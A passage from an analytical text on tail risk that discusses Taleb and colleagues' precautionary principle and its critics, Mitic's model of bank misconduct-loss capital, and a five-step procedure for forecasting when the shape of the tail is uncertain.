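Nobody can insure against the end of civilisation. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that such risks call for a different rule. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some losses are irreversible. A gambler who loses everything cannot play again, and an extinct species does not return. They call this ruin.
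2. Small risks of ruin accumulate. A risk of one in 10,000 taken 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of ending in ruin, and taken 10,000 times it has a 63% chance.
3. Ruin lasts forever, so its total harm is infinite. Multiplied by any probability above zero, it outweighs every finite benefit.
4. Uncertainty about a model widens the range of possible outcomes, which raises the chance of ruin, especially when tails are fat. Doubts about the science are therefore a reason for more caution.
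5. Evidence of ruin would come too late to be useful, so anyone who proposes a risky action has to show that it is safe.

The rule covers only harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning it can spread through the whole system. Crossing a road does not qualify, because one pedestrian's mistake does not kill everyone else. Taleb and colleagues would also leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since its accidents are local. But they apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

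Nordhaus's objection to the dismal theorem also applies to the third step, which makes the tiniest chance of ruin as unacceptable as a large one. Refusing an action can also carry some risk of ruin, for example if the action would have prevented a pandemic, and the rule then forbids both choices. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as having practically zero probability, arguing that life has survived countless natural variations over three billion years. But this means judging how small a probability must be before people may ignore it, and if the harm is infinite, no probability above zero is small enough.

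The second step holds only if the risk stays about the same each time. If a risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves with every repetition, the total risk never exceeds one in 5,000. Society can therefore take some risks of ruin indefinitely if it keeps making them smaller.

Most published critics attack the argument's application to crops. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) calls the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and "biologically naive". The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, says the worldwide crop failure scenario ignores biological constraints. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) denies that genetically modified organisms are a meaningful category.

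Taleb and colleagues argue that biologists are the wrong experts to judge the risk from crops, just as a carpenter is the wrong person to ask about the odds at roulette. A probabilist can calculate how small risks add up, but only after learning whether ruin is possible. For crops, biologists have to answer that question, because the answer cannot be derived from the mathematics of tails.

Daily Maverick (2019) objects to the burden of proof, comparing it to jailing people on suspicion unless they can prove their innocence. The comparison is fair for ordinary risks, and Taleb and colleagues would agree, since they want this burden of proof only for extreme risks. The statistician Gelman (2015), by contrast, was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective.

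A more modest version of the argument applies even when the possible harm is finite. When nobody can estimate the tail, people can favor reversible actions and local trials, because a failure then does little damage and provides information. Taleb and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with barriers that stop shocks from spreading. These barriers limit losses across a whole system, much as a policy limit does for an insurer.

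### The cost of assuming too fat a tail

Caution is costly for banks because they cannot lend the capital they have to hold against rare losses. *Conduct Risk* (Mitic, 2017) describes losses from misconduct, such as compensation for customers who were sold unsuitable insurance, which had cost British banks about £40 billion by October 2016.

The required capital is the yearly total that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years. Mitic modelled about 190,000 payments to customers and estimated it at £260 million. But the rules require banks to combine losses that arise from the same event. That left only 30 very large losses, for which standard fat-tailed models gave about £3,700 million. If capital costs 5% a year to hold, the extra capital costs about £170 million a year.

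Mitic considers the higher figure grossly inflated. The combined losses are all large, so the fitted model extends a tail that already starts at an extreme level. But the lower figure treats the payments as independent, even though a single decision to sell a bad product can lead to thousands of them at once. Part of the increase may therefore be real.

Mitic proposes reducing the capital by using a distribution whose density falls as e^(−x⁴/(2s⁴)), where s sets the scale. Its tail is much thinner than a bell curve's. Mitic reports that it fits most of twelve sets of combined losses acceptably and that the results agree with the losses projected for the following year.

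The new figures look far too low in at least two cases. One set has 33 losses over five years, the largest €1,208 million, yet the model sets capital at only €504 million. That is less than half of the largest recorded loss, and less than the average yearly total of about €612 million. In another set, the capital is €171 million and the largest loss is €264 million. The capital should cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, so agreement with next year's projected losses is also a poor test of it. Mitic has identified a real problem with fat-tailed models, but the bank still faces the risk that this replacement leaves out of the calculation.

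We can compare the costs of the two errors using the example of the $10 billion regional loss. Suppose a sea wall would last 50 years and prevent all damage from events of at least that size. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, it would save an average of $34 million under the power law and about $50 under the exponential. A government that wrongly assumes the power law could waste up to $34 million, and one that wrongly assumes the exponential could forgo about as much in expected savings. With a 10% weight on the power law, the wall is worth building if it costs less than about $3.4 million. A $50 million wall would be too expensive even under the power law.

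### A sequence for forecasters

A forecaster who cannot identify the tail can still give useful advice by working in this order:

1. **Name the quantity.** The forecast should state the unit of loss, the place, the period and whether it covers a single event or a yearly total. The same misconduct payments gave £260 million or £3,700 million depending on what counted as one loss.
2. **Find the physical ceiling.** Then check whether it is close enough to matter. For the American storms, even a ceiling as low as $1 trillion would reduce the Lomax chance of a $200 billion year by less than 1%.
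3. **Fit several tails.** The list should include at least one fat tail, one intermediate tail and, unless the evidence excludes it, one thin tail. It is best to fix the list before anyone sees what each tail implies for profits or capital. Mercure and Baricuatro (2026), in *Transition risks are also fat-tailed*, warn of a similar conflict of interest in climate scenarios for the financial industry, where data providers may ask their paying clients for the expert judgements that fill gaps in the data.
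4. **Report the spread.** Give the estimate under each tail at the size that matters, and the weights behind any average. For a $200 billion storm year, that means reporting 1 in 220, 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 60,000 alongside the average of 1 in 870. The forecast should also say how much the answer depends on other things, such as the trend in losses or the number of events a year.
5. **State which decisions survive.** Selling cover for storm losses between $20.0 billion and $43.7 billion at $3.5 billion a year would be profitable on average under all three tails. Selling unlimited cover above that layer at $2 billion a year would be profitable under the Weibull and the Lomax and would lose money under the lognormal. An insurer that sells it is betting on the tail, and should either add a limit or say why it rejects the lognormal.
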